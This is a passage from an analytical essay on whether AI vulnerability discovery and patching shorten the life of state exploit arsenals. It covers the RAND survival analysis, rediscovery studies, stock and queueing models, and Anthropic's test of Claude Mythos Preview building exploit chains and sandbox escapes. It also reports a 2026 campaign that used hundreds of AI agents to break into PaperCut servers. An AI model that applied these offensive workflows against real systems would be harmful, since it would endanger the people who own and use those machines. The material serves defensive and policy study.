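# Whether AI bug finding and automated patching speed up the turnover of cyber arsenals

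## What is a cyber arsenal, and how long did exploits last before AI?

A cyber arsenal is the stock of usable exploits held by a state or the companies that supply it. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a software defect to get into a computer, read what is on it or take it over. Intelligence agencies, militaries, police forces and criminals all build and buy exploits. Outsiders rarely see these stocks, but in 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files from the US Central Intelligence Agency under the name Vault 7. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, wrote in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, that the CIA was using fourteen exploits against Apple's iOS, four of which were bought.

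When a software maker repairs a defect, an exploit that relies on it stops working on every machine that receives the repair, and its holder has to find another. AI systems can now find defects, build exploits and write repairs, so they could add exploits to arsenals while also making existing ones useless. Judging which effect is larger requires knowing how long exploits lasted when people did most of the searching. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from two 2017 studies, whose headline numbers seem to conflict, and from the experience of people who sell exploits.

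### Flaws, exploits and patches

A phone might open incoming photographs automatically to show a preview, using code that relies on the size written in each file. If that size is wrong, the code writes past the end of the memory reserved for the image. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a software defect that someone can use to make a system do what its owner did not allow. A file that overwrites just the right bytes to make the phone run an attacker's commands is an exploit. Stagefright, a similar flaw in Android that researchers disclosed in 2015, let an attacker hijack a phone by sending it a crafted media message, with no action by the user (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017).

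As long as the phone's maker does not know about the flaw, both the flaw and the exploit are called zero-days, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the flaw is public, they become n-days. The maker releases a patch, but each owner has to install it. That can take months, and the n-day exploit keeps working against everyone who has not updated. Smeets writes in the Council on Foreign Relations essay that mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations still rely mainly on known exploits.

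On a modern phone, the photograph exploit would not get far alone. The code that reads pictures runs in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the system with few rights, so the attacker needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox and perhaps a third to take over the operating system. Several exploits that must all work in sequence are called an exploit chain. Chains are fragile because losing any one exploit breaks the whole chain. If each of three flaws independently has a 10% chance of being exposed in a given year, the chain has about a 27% chance of breaking that year.

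### How an exploit is lost

Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only temporarily, to a degree and in a way that sets them apart from other weapons. A Vice article that argues against comparing exploits with missiles points to part of the reason. A vendor can fix the flaw that an exploit uses, and anyone who has the code can share it in a text file.

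Smeets offers six propositions to explain why some cyber weapons expire faster than others. Some concern the kind of flaw the weapon uses, the access it needs and its payload, meaning the code that does the damage after entry. Others concern the attacker and the defender. Smeets also argues that the temporary nature of cyber weapons favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing what they lose. It also changes states' incentives to cooperate on offence and means that cyber programmes must be funded differently from conventional weapons. It may also help explain why states have deployed cyber weapons so little compared with espionage tools.

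An exploit can go in several ways, and they leave very different traces in the data.

A collision, or rediscovery, happens when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds. The standard case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large part of the web, which sat in the code for years before a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. A collision ends an exploit only if the second finder tells the vendor or the public. The discovery of a similar flaw can also end an exploit. After analysts learned that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had used flaws in the handling of fonts, security researchers looked for more and essentially wiped out the class, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US policy research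 organisation.

Using an exploit also risks losing it, though people often overstate this risk. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, dispute some writers' claim that a cyber weapon works only once. They argue that the victim first has to detect the attack, find the flaw, and take the weapon apart, then write and apply a patch. A careful attacker may get many uses before the patch is applied.

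Leaks are rarer, but each does more damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and one of the exposed flaws made the WannaCry worm possible.

Ordinary software maintenance can also remove a flaw by accident, when a programmer rewrites a module for reasons unrelated to security. The exploit still works on old versions, which is why Ablon and Bogart compare such flaws to zombies. Rewriting can instead make a flaw exploitable. In one case in their records, a flaw that was useless in the 32-bit version of a system became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and then lasted more than five years.

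Finally, the maker of a platform can add a defence that blocks a whole technique without fixing any individual flaw. Before 2007, exploit builders preferred to corrupt the stack, an orderly region of a program's memory. Security vendors responded with protections such as shuffling the addresses so that attackers could not predict them. Builders moved to the heap, a messier region, and by 2010 it had more protections too. A new defence may block many exploits at about the same time, so a single yearly rate may describe the losses poorly.

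### What RAND measured

Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group that builds exploits, which they call BUSBY. Outsiders almost never get such records. Some of the group's researchers had worked for nation-states, and many of its products went to nation-states. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding some 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

Three analysts went through the exploit code and its documentation to establish when BUSBY had found each flaw and when the exploit first worked reliably. Then they searched the web and the public vulnerability databases, for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw, to see whether anybody else had published it. By March 2016 the stock looked like this:

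| What had become of the exploit | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw still unpublished in a maintained product | 66 | 31.9% |
| Flaw still unpublished in a product that the vendor no longer maintains | 13 | 6.3% |
| Outsiders found the flaw; an advisory or patch followed | 69 | 33.3% |
| Outsiders described the flaw in public, without an advisory | 6 | 2.9% |
| BUSBY itself disclosed the flaw | 8 | 3.9% |
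| A code change removed the flaw from current versions | 21 | 10.1% |
| Uncertain | 24 | 11.6% |

A simple average of the lifetimes would be misleading because many of the exploits were still usable when the study ended. Nobody knows how long those would last, and leaving them out would exclude the most durable ones. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, so Ablon and Bogart used methods from medical research.

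The first was the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each age when exploits are lost, the method multiplies the survival curve by the share that survived, 1 − d/n, where n is the number of exploits still under observation at that age and d is the number lost. Exploits that are still secret count in n for as long as the analysts could follow them. The calculation used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or lost through an outsider's disclosure. On this estimate, a quarter of exploits were lost within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years, and three quarters within 9.53 years.

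The survival curve does not reach zero, so the mean life cannot be calculated directly from it. Ablon and Bogart instead estimated it with an exponential model, which assumes that an exploit runs the same risk of loss in every year of its life. The model gave a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. It fit the data reasonably well but overestimated early survival. It predicted that a quarter of the exploits would last less than two years, but a quarter actually lasted less than 1.51 years.

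The type of flaw, the platform, the type of exploit and whether the source code was open all failed to predict whether an exploit would have a long or short life. So few exploits were lost that the comparison could have revealed only a large difference.

Replacing an exploit was quick by comparison. Once BUSBY had a usable flaw, the median time to a fully working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, 71% took a month or less, and the slowest took 955 days. These figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which BUSBY did not record. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that the search usually took between two weeks and three months, with an average of about a month. A skilled team could therefore find a flaw and build a working exploit in roughly two months, and the exploit would typically last for years.

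The 6.9-year estimate could be off in either direction. The analysts counted an exploit as still secret if a search of less than an hour turned up nothing, and in most cases BUSBY did not let them run the exploit against the current version of the software. They will have missed some exploits that were no longer secret, which makes the estimate too long. Leaving out the 20 to 30 missing exploits has the opposite effect, since an exploit in current use is probably still secret.

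The calculation also leaves out the 21 exploits that a code change had removed, which is a larger omission. If those 21 had been in stock about as long as the others, adding them would cut the mean life to roughly six years. The cut might be larger, because the exploit builders Ablon and Bogart interviewed said they lost exploits to code changes most often, ahead of rediscovery. The counts in the table do not support that ranking, and the study does not resolve the difference.

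### Why 5.7% a year is not one in 6.9

The study's other well-known figure is 5.7% (more exactly 5.76%), the share of a stockpile that others find and disclose within a year. This seems inconsistent with an average exploit life of 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, that average implies a yearly loss rate of 1/6.9, or about 14.5%. Because the stock shrinks during the year, the share lost after twelve months is slightly lower, 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, which is still more than twice 5.7%.

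The way the smaller number was calculated explains this. Ablon describes the method in conference slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Over a set interval, such as 365 days, the group finds new flaws and keeps them. At the end, it checks which of its flaws others have disclosed, discards those, and carries the rest forward. Each interval gives one percentage, and the collision rate is the median of those percentages.

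Each step lowers the figure. First, the stock in this calculation is larger, with 192 exploits compared with 127 in the survival analysis. It includes exploits that a code change had removed and exploits of unknown status, which add to the total but can hardly ever be counted as found by someone else. If these had been in stock as long as the rest, including them would by itself lower the figure from 14.5% to about 10%. Recently added exploits lower it further, because an exploit added in the last month of an interval counts in full even though it had only that month in which to be lost.

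The median yearly loss describes a typical year, but it cannot be used to work out how much of a holder's stock will be gone after ten years, because most of the loss falls in atypical years. The standard deviation of the yearly shares was 6.79 percentage points, more than the median itself. Since a share cannot fall below zero, some years must have had heavy losses. If the shares lost in five years were 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24%, for example, the median would be 6% and the mean 9%.

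The measured rate of loss depends on the length of the interval. For 90-day intervals the median was 0.87%, or only about 3.5% a year. For 30-day and one-day intervals it was zero, because most of them had no losses. A true rate of loss would not fall to zero just because the intervals were shorter. With all fourteen years as one interval, the figure was 40%, which includes the eight flaws that BUSBY itself disclosed. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge this dependence and warn that people can pick an interval to suit their case, but the 5.7% figure has spread more widely than the warning.

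The 14.5% figure is therefore the better pre-AI baseline for the depletion rate, which is the share of an arsenal's exploits that become unusable each year. But it measures how fast exploits stop being secret, and an exploit for a publicly known flaw remains useful against unpatched machines. An arsenal that counts n-days therefore empties more slowly than one that counts only zero-days.

### Higher figures from bug reports and from a seller

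Herr, Schneier and Morris, working at Harvard, had no access to anyone's secret stock, so they used the bug records of four widely used pieces of software to count how often two different parties had reported the same flaw. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
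| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected numbers. The first version, from July 2017, gave rates for Chrome and Firefox that were about three percentage points higher. Many of the Chrome "duplicates" turned out to be the same flaw reported twice by Google's own automatic testing system or by one person. Herr and colleagues then checked the duplicates by hand and kept only those from two different parties. They still count cases where Google's testing system and an outsider found the same flaw, on the reasonable ground that attackers can run the same sort of tool.

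They directly disputed RAND's result, especially its claim that less than 1% of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days. In their own data, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had a second finder within three months. But RAND's 0.87% is a median across many 90-day periods with few rediscoveries, so much of that gap may come from the choice of statistic. RAND's survival analysis gave 14.5%, which falls within the 10.8 to 21.9% range from the three larger bug databases, so the two studies look closer on that measure.

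That agreement is partly luck, because the two teams measured different things. Herr and colleagues can count a rediscovery only between the first report of a flaw and its public disclosure, since nobody gains by reporting it after that. For some open-source projects, that window may be as short as a week. If people kept rediscovering flaws at the same pace, a rate of 12.7% within such short windows would mean a much higher rate over a full year. Incomplete records also lower the count. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two discoverers of Heartbleed.

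Other features of the data also make the rediscovery rate higher than it would be for an arsenal. Bug-bounty hunters focus on the same products and watch each other's work, so their finds are not fully independent. The flaws that two people find are also probably easier to find. Figures that the bug-bounty firm Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest this, with rediscoveries making up 16.9% of reports in its most severe class, against 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. A state that picks flaws for operations will tend to hold ones that are harder to find. Herr and colleagues compare some flaws to bread, which goes stale, and others to salted herring, which keeps.

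The shortest estimate came from Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for both attack and defence. In *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he told Motherboard that the average shelf life in his experience was closer to one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. If exploits faced a constant risk of expiring, an average life of one year would mean losing 63% of a stock within twelve months.

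Brown gave no data, but at least two explanations could reconcile this estimate with RAND's. One is that exploit lifetimes had shortened. Brown said that patching and disclosure had become far more common over roughly the previous five years, whereas BUSBY's records go back to 2002. Ablon and Bogart do not settle this. In their summary, they report that flaws from after 2008 came to light faster than earlier ones, but in their data chapter they report that a number of exploits from 2008 onwards lasted longer, and they call the possible reasons speculation. The other explanation is that a seller remembers the exploits that ended. BUSBY had bought nine exploits from outsiders, and the seven that ended in disclosure had lasted 521 days on average, not far from Brown's figure. An average over finished cases leaves out exploits that have not yet ended, which is the error survival analysis is designed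 to avoid. The two explanations may both hold, but there is still reason for caution in using 6.9 years as the baseline, because Brown, who sold exploits for a living, thought it several times too long.

### Public disclosure as a stand-in for a rival's discovery

Both studies count publicly announced discoveries, but critics of government stockpiles worry mostly about secret ones, such as when a Russian or Chinese service finds a flaw the NSA already holds and keeps quiet. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret collections but could get only one, so they used public disclosures in place of the other. They call it a "weak assumption" that public finders resemble secret ones.

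The error could go either way. Rival services may use similar methods and want the same targets, in which case they would find the same bugs as each other more often than the same bugs as bounty hunters. But a service that already has a few good exploits for a target has little reason to look for more, which keeps the overlap small. Clary (2017) adds in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that American agencies have different operational needs from their foreign rivals and may search in quite different software. Clary also cites the security specialists Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. Neither side publishes its list, so this lack of evidence is only weak support for a small overlap.

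In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of the NSA's stock and suggested that rediscovery of the NSA's flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this estimate from the revision, saying that no public research shows how government-held flaws differ from others. Their remaining evidence is a sample of five serious flaws from the Shadow Brokers leak, one of which (20%) had already been used in someone else's attacks and patched before the leak. They advise scepticism about this figure because nobody knows what part of the NSA's stock the five represent.

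The objection matters more for whether governments should disclose the flaws they hold than for how long exploits last. If a rival finds the same flaw and stays silent, the first holder's exploit still works, but it is no longer exclusive. The rival can now protect its own machines, so the exploit may fail against the targets the holder cares about most. Everywhere else, the exploit is lost only when the vendor learns of the flaw, which is close to what the RAND survival analysis records. A silent rival also adds to the later risk because it may use the exploit carefully or carelessly, and careless use may get it caught, but that loss would appear in the public record like any other. Theft is harder to account for. None of the builders Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought they had lost an exploit through a leak or a customer's use of it, but builders seldom learn what customers do with an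 exploit after the sale.

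## What would it mean for turnover to speed up?

Before AI, a skilled team could find a flaw and build an exploit in about two months, and the exploit could then work for years. AI could shorten both the time it takes to build an exploit and the time the exploit keeps working. Whether arsenals grow or shrink depends on which falls further, and a simple model of additions and losses covers most of the possibilities.

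### Additions, losses and the level where they balance

Suppose a holder adds r usable exploits a year (the replenishment rate) and loses them at a yearly rate of d per exploit held (the depletion rate). A stock of S exploits then changes by r − d × S a year. It grows when S is below r/d and shrinks when S is above it, so it settles at S = r/d, where additions equal losses. If every exploit faces the same constant risk of loss, the mean life is 1/d years.

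A hypothetical holder that adds 10 exploits a year, with RAND's mean life of 6.9 years, would have a d of 0.145 and a stock that settles at 69 exploits. Because d is an instantaneous rate, it can be greater than 1. If d were 1.45, an exploit would last about eight months on average, and 1 − e^(−d), or 77%, of today's stock would be gone after a year.

If only the holder gets faster, adding 50 exploits a year, the stock grows toward 345, but each exploit still lasts 6.9 years. The holder eventually loses 50 exploits a year instead of 10. Someone counting losses could mistake this for faster turnover, but the share of the stock lost each year is the same. The stock also grows slowly, reaching about 106 after a year and taking 4.8 years to cover half the distance to 345.

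*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey 2016) used flows like these to estimate the American stock of zero-days. Healey judged that the government had kept dozens of flaws a year until 2014, when the White House took over decisions about disclosure, and fewer than ten a year after that. Assuming, among other things, that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about 12 months, Healey put the stock in the dozens and found it hard to reach an estimate much above 50 or 60.

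That answer depends heavily on how long flaws are assumed to last. Suppose the government kept 36 flaws a year before 2014 and 9 a year afterwards. With Healey's half-life alone, a stock that had levelled off would hold about 52 flaws at the start of 2014 and 23 two years later. With RAND's mean life, the same additions would give about 248 and 201.

Tierney, Wilson and colleagues at RAND also used a stock model to estimate the cost of a US Marine Corps cyber weapons programme in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. Their purchasing plan, invented for illustration, was to build 20 cyber capabilities a year, three quarters of them exploits, so that at least five would be working at all times. They estimated that this would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. The programme had to be larger if the capabilities had shorter lives.

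They estimated lifetimes from 233 known flaws, measuring from the last major software release before a flaw's discovery to the release of its patch. The mean was 1,115 days for enterprise IT infrastructure, 126 for desktop software and 73 for web development tools. With 20 new capabilities a year, the formula r/d gives about 61 working capabilities for infrastructure, seven for desktop software and four for web tools, which falls short of the target. These lifetimes are rough. The sample includes only flaws that had already been found and patched, which biases the estimates downwards, but the measurement starts before anyone had built an exploit, which biases them upwards.

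Differences this large make a single depletion rate misleading. If a holder adds five exploits a year for desktop software and five for enterprise infrastructure, it ends up with about 17, of which 15 are for infrastructure. Making the desktop exploits expire ten times as fast would reduce the total only to about 15.4.

### How defenders' finds reach the arsenal

For the exploits already in stock to expire sooner, something has to change outside the holder's workshop. It helps to split the depletion rate into two parts:

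d = b + f × v

The base rate b covers accidental code changes, leaks, exploits caught in use and new platform defences. The second part covers defenders' own searches. The rate at which defenders find and repair flaws in the relevant software, as a share of all its flaws, is f. The overlap v is how likely a held flaw is to be repaired through these searches, relative to an average flaw. It is 1 if held flaws are just as likely as others to be repaired, and 0 if defenders never find them.

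Suppose b is 0.025, f is 0.12 and v is 1, so d is 0.145. If AI makes f five times as large, d rises to 0.625 and the mean life of an exploit falls to 1.6 years. But if the new tools mostly find shallow flaws that no intelligence service would keep, v might fall to 0.2. Then d would stay at 0.145, and defenders would repair five times as many flaws without shortening that mean life.

Only repaired flaws count towards f, and the gap between finding and repairing them can be wide. Aspen Digital reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 vulnerabilities. Anthropic, the AI company that reported the results, disclosed an estimated 530 serious ones to maintainers. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75, and several had asked the company to slow down.

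*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this bottleneck. Findings join a backlog, and an organisation can repair only so many in each period. Once usable findings arrive faster than that, further findings lengthen the backlog and f stops rising. In a simulation of 260 linked systems with discovery at eight times its normal rate, doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system, while strengthening the barriers between systems without adding repair capacity left 0.88.

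Overload may also lower v. Faghani assumes that triage, the sorting of findings by urgency, gets worse when there are more reports than staff can handle, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. Arsenals probably contain more of the dangerous flaws. However, Faghani chose the size of this effect for the model and did not estimate it from real organisations.

A burst of discovery also differs from a lasting increase. When defenders first use a new tool on old code, they may find flaws that have built up over decades. In Faghani's model, later findings depend on how quickly new flaws enter the software, though whether the supply can run out is a separate question. If one such sweep destroyed half of a 69-exploit arsenal in a year and d then returned to 0.145, the holder's later exploits would last as long as before. At its old building rate, the holder would need 4.8 years to regain half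 of the loss.

### When both sides speed up

The stock grows if replenishment rises by a larger factor than depletion, and shrinks if depletion rises by more. The cases below are invented and all start from the same holder.

| Change | Added a year | Depletion rate | Settled stock | Mean life | Share of current stock gone in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0.145 | 69 | 6.9 years | 13.5% |
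| Additions ×5 | 50 | 0.145 | 345 | 6.9 years | 13.5% |
| Additions ×5, depletion ×5 | 50 | 0.725 | 69 | 1.4 years | 52% |
| Additions ×5, depletion ×2 | 50 | 0.29 | about 172 | 3.4 years | 25% |
| Additions ×2, depletion ×10 | 20 | 1.45 | about 14 | 8 months | 77% |

When both rates rise fivefold, the holder still has 69 exploits. But if it plans an operation around one exploit 18 months ahead, the chance that the exploit will still be secret by then falls from 80% to 34%. An arsenal can also grow as turnover speeds up. In the fourth case, turnover doubles and the arsenal grows to two and a half times its old size.

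Timing also affects the size of the stock. If depletion rises fivefold a year before the holder can build any faster, the stock drops from 69 to about 40 in that year. If building then speeds up fivefold too, the stock recovers to only about 55 after another year.

### Why chains break sooner

An exploit chain breaks when it loses any one link. If a chain has n independent links, each with depletion rate d and no replacement, its depletion rate is n × d and its mean life is 1/(n × d). At a d of 0.145 per year, a single exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and a three-link chain lasts 2.3 years. If depletion rises fivefold, the same chain lasts about five and a half months on average.

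Before AI, if the holder has two interchangeable exploits for each of the three links, the chain's mean life rises from 2.3 to 4.8 years. Ablon and Bogart advise the offensive side to keep a few flaws for each software package and to plan around a specific flaw only for short-term operations.

Multiplying by n also assumes that the links fail independently. If one rewrite or new defence tends to break several links together, the chain breaks less often than the formula predicts. The rate n × d is therefore an upper limit for a chain without spares, and the lower limit is d, when all the links always fail together.

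### Patch release and patch installation

An exploit stops being a zero-day when a patch is released, but it can still be used against a particular machine until the patch is installed there. In the formula above, d measures how quickly exploits lose their zero-day status.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the release and installation of patches separately. Vendors had a patch ready before disclosure for 78% of flaws. For the rest, the fitted curve has half the patches arriving within about ten days. Installation was much slower, taking about 100 days to reach half of systems. If each unpatched system has the same chance of being patched each day, that implies an average wait of 144 days.

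For flaws disclosed before a patch existed, they then multiplied the share of systems still unpatched by the chance that someone had built an exploit. The result peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Eliminating the delay in writing patches changed the result only slightly. Installing patches five times as fast helped more, including when attackers could build exploits instantly.

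The time targets take to install patches matters more to an arsenal as zero-day lives get shorter. With a zero-day life of 6.9 years, the average 144-day wait for installation makes up about 5% of an exploit's total useful life. If depletion rises tenfold, the zero-day life falls to about eight months and the wait makes up 36% of the total. Even if vendors released a patch the moment a holder finished its exploit, the exploit would still work against an average machine for nearly five months. That average may overstate the exploit's value, since a careful target may patch quickly and watch for attacks on the now-public flaw.

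Recent figures suggest that organisations are installing patches more slowly. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach report, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research by attackers, so that surge cannot explain the decline. The security firm Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion repair records to Verizon's report. Its article *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind.

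### Why equal speed-ups need not cancel out

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a queue model that tracks each flaw and the attackers who gather around it, whereas the stock model tracks the holder. It assumes that new flaws appear at random at an average rate γ and that a defender discovers each one at a constant average rate δ. Discovered flaws join a single queue, and the defender repairs them in order of discovery at an average rate μ. In the model, all exposure ends when the patch is complete, so the time needed to install it is not modeled separately.

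Because new flaws keep arriving, only the spare patching capacity, μ − γ, can shorten the queue. If μ is 1.0 and γ is 0.8, the spare capacity is 0.2, and a flaw takes an average of 1/0.2 = 5 time units to be repaired, including the wait.

Attackers, meanwhile, find the flaw independently, and each active attacker draws in others at rate λ. Each exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves, so the group's net growth rate is λ − θ. Cosandal and colleagues have in mind events like a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, got code running on a victim's machine in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

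The main result is that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attacker growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the spare patching capacity. The chance that a flaw stays open for a long time shrinks exponentially, at a pace set by the slower of those two defensive rates, while the expected number of attackers grows exponentially. If the number of attackers grows at least as fast as the chance shrinks, the rare flaws that stay open longest add enough exploits to make the average infinite. Most flaws still have a finite and perhaps small number of exploits.

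Their worked example doubles the AI-assisted abilities of both sides:

| Quantity | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |
| Mean time a flaw stays open | 9 units | 2.8 units |

The doubling has unequal effects because Cosandal and colleagues keep two rates fixed. Attackers attract others twice as fast (0.8 instead of 0.4) but still leave at a rate of 0.25, so their net growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55, nearly fourfold. Patching capacity doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 while new flaws still arrive at 0.8, so spare capacity rises sixfold. The discovery rate only doubles, and attacker growth overtakes it.

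The last row, which follows from their formula for a flaw's life, matters most for turnover because it shows that faster turnover can coincide with more harm. Flaws stay open for less than a third as long, yet expected exploitation goes from 34 to unbounded.

The outcome also depends on how defenders divide their effort between discovery and patching. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if both draw on one fixed budget, the best split makes the discovery rate equal the spare patching capacity. In the doubled case, the discovery rate and spare capacity would each be 0.85, well above attacker growth of 0.55. Their formula then gives about 3.8 expected exploits per flaw, far below the original 34. So the same doubling could help defenders a great deal if they can move effort from patching to discovery one for one, as the budget rule assumes.

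Doubling every rate, including the arrival of flaws and the departure of attackers, would leave the count at 34 per flaw, but exploits per year would double because flaws would arrive twice as often. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), shows this effect in a simpler model. Multiplying the arrival, exploitation and patching rates by four did not change the distribution of open flaws, but it raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When patching stayed at its old speed, exploits rose to 13.23.

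The condition in the October model fits publicly known flaws better than a secret arsenal. A service with a good zero-day tries to stop others from learning about it, so no crowd of attackers gathers, and the service can use the same exploit many times instead of leaving after one success. The model also makes the strong assumption that the crowd grows without limit. In Cosandal and colleagues' second version, attackers' interest fades and the expected number of exploits stays finite.

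### Where the constant rates break down

All these calculations treat the risk of loss as constant over time, but real repair times are more uneven. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Many flaws disappeared quickly, but a few lasted a very long time. The time between finds and the time to repair both had heavy tails, meaning that very long delays were much more common than a constant rate implies.

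These were flaws that defenders already knew about, so the pattern may not carry over to secret ones. If it does, an exploit that has survived for five years is more likely to last another year than one the holder finished last week. The settled stock would still equal yearly additions times mean life, as long as the mean is finite. But faster discovery might eliminate the short-lived exploits while barely reducing the number of old, durable ones.

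The stock model also treats replenishment and depletion as separate, though both sides may use the same AI tools. Suppose the holder keeps adding 10 exploits a year by its old methods, with a mean life of 6.9 years, and adds another 40 a year with an AI tool that defenders also run. If those 40 last only about eight months on average, the stock settles at about 97, up from 69, even though additions have risen fivefold. The depletion rate for the whole arsenal rises from 0.145 to 0.52 a year, even though exploits found by the old methods last as long as before.

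## How fast can AI refill an arsenal?

The exploit builders whose records RAND studied needed about a month to find a flaw and a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. If AI cut only the building time, to half a day, each exploit would still take about 30 days instead of 52, so the arsenal would refill less than twice as fast. Results published since April 2026 show that both steps have become much faster on some software. But most flaws that AI finds never become exploits, and many of the exploits would be little use to an intelligence service.

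### How an AI agent looks for flaws

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, opening files, running programs, reading the results and choosing its next step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, as such an agent. The researchers put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph telling it to find a vulnerability.

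The model reads the code until it suspects a bug, such as a length that the program never checks. It then runs the program to check. If the suspicion is wrong, the model revises it or moves on, sometimes adding debugging code to find out what happened. It finishes by reporting that it found nothing, or by submitting a bug report with an input that reproduces the problem.

How much anyone can trust a model's bug report depends on the type of flaw. When a program writes outside its reserved memory, a checking tool can catch the illegal access as it happens. Using such a tool, Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that lets in the wrong person runs without visible errors, so the model has to infer what the programmers intended, and no tool can confirm whether it is right.

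To cover a large program, Carlini and colleagues run many copies of the model in parallel, each starting from a different file. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and the copies start with the highest-scoring files. Another copy then reads each report and discards bugs that are real but trivial. For closed-source software, the model first reconstructs plausible source code from the program file. This matters for arsenals because many valuable targets are closed-source. Working this way, the team found exploit chains for desktop operating systems and flaws that gave it full control of smartphones.

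### What Mythos Preview found and built

In about a month of testing, the team collected thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Outsiders could check very little at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

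Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe at greatest length would make poor weapons. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, lets a remote attacker crash a machine but not break into it. Carlini and colleagues thought a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a serious memory error in software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server, but could not build a working exploit for it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans.

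The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of the machine. It did this within several hours, with no human help after the first instruction. The defences that usually stop this type of attack happened not to apply to that code. On Linux, the model built nearly a dozen chains of two to four flaws that take an attacker from an ordinary account to full control. It also built exploits for every major web browser, including one that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

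The group RAND studied built 207 exploits in fourteen years, or about 15 a year. A small team produced roughly 15 in several weeks, counting the Linux chains, the FreeBSD exploit and one exploit for each major browser. That rate would be about ten times higher. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, since the Linux exploits are useless without an account on the machine, while the group RAND studied was building products that nation-states would buy. This was also the model's first pass over the code, and it may find less in later passes.

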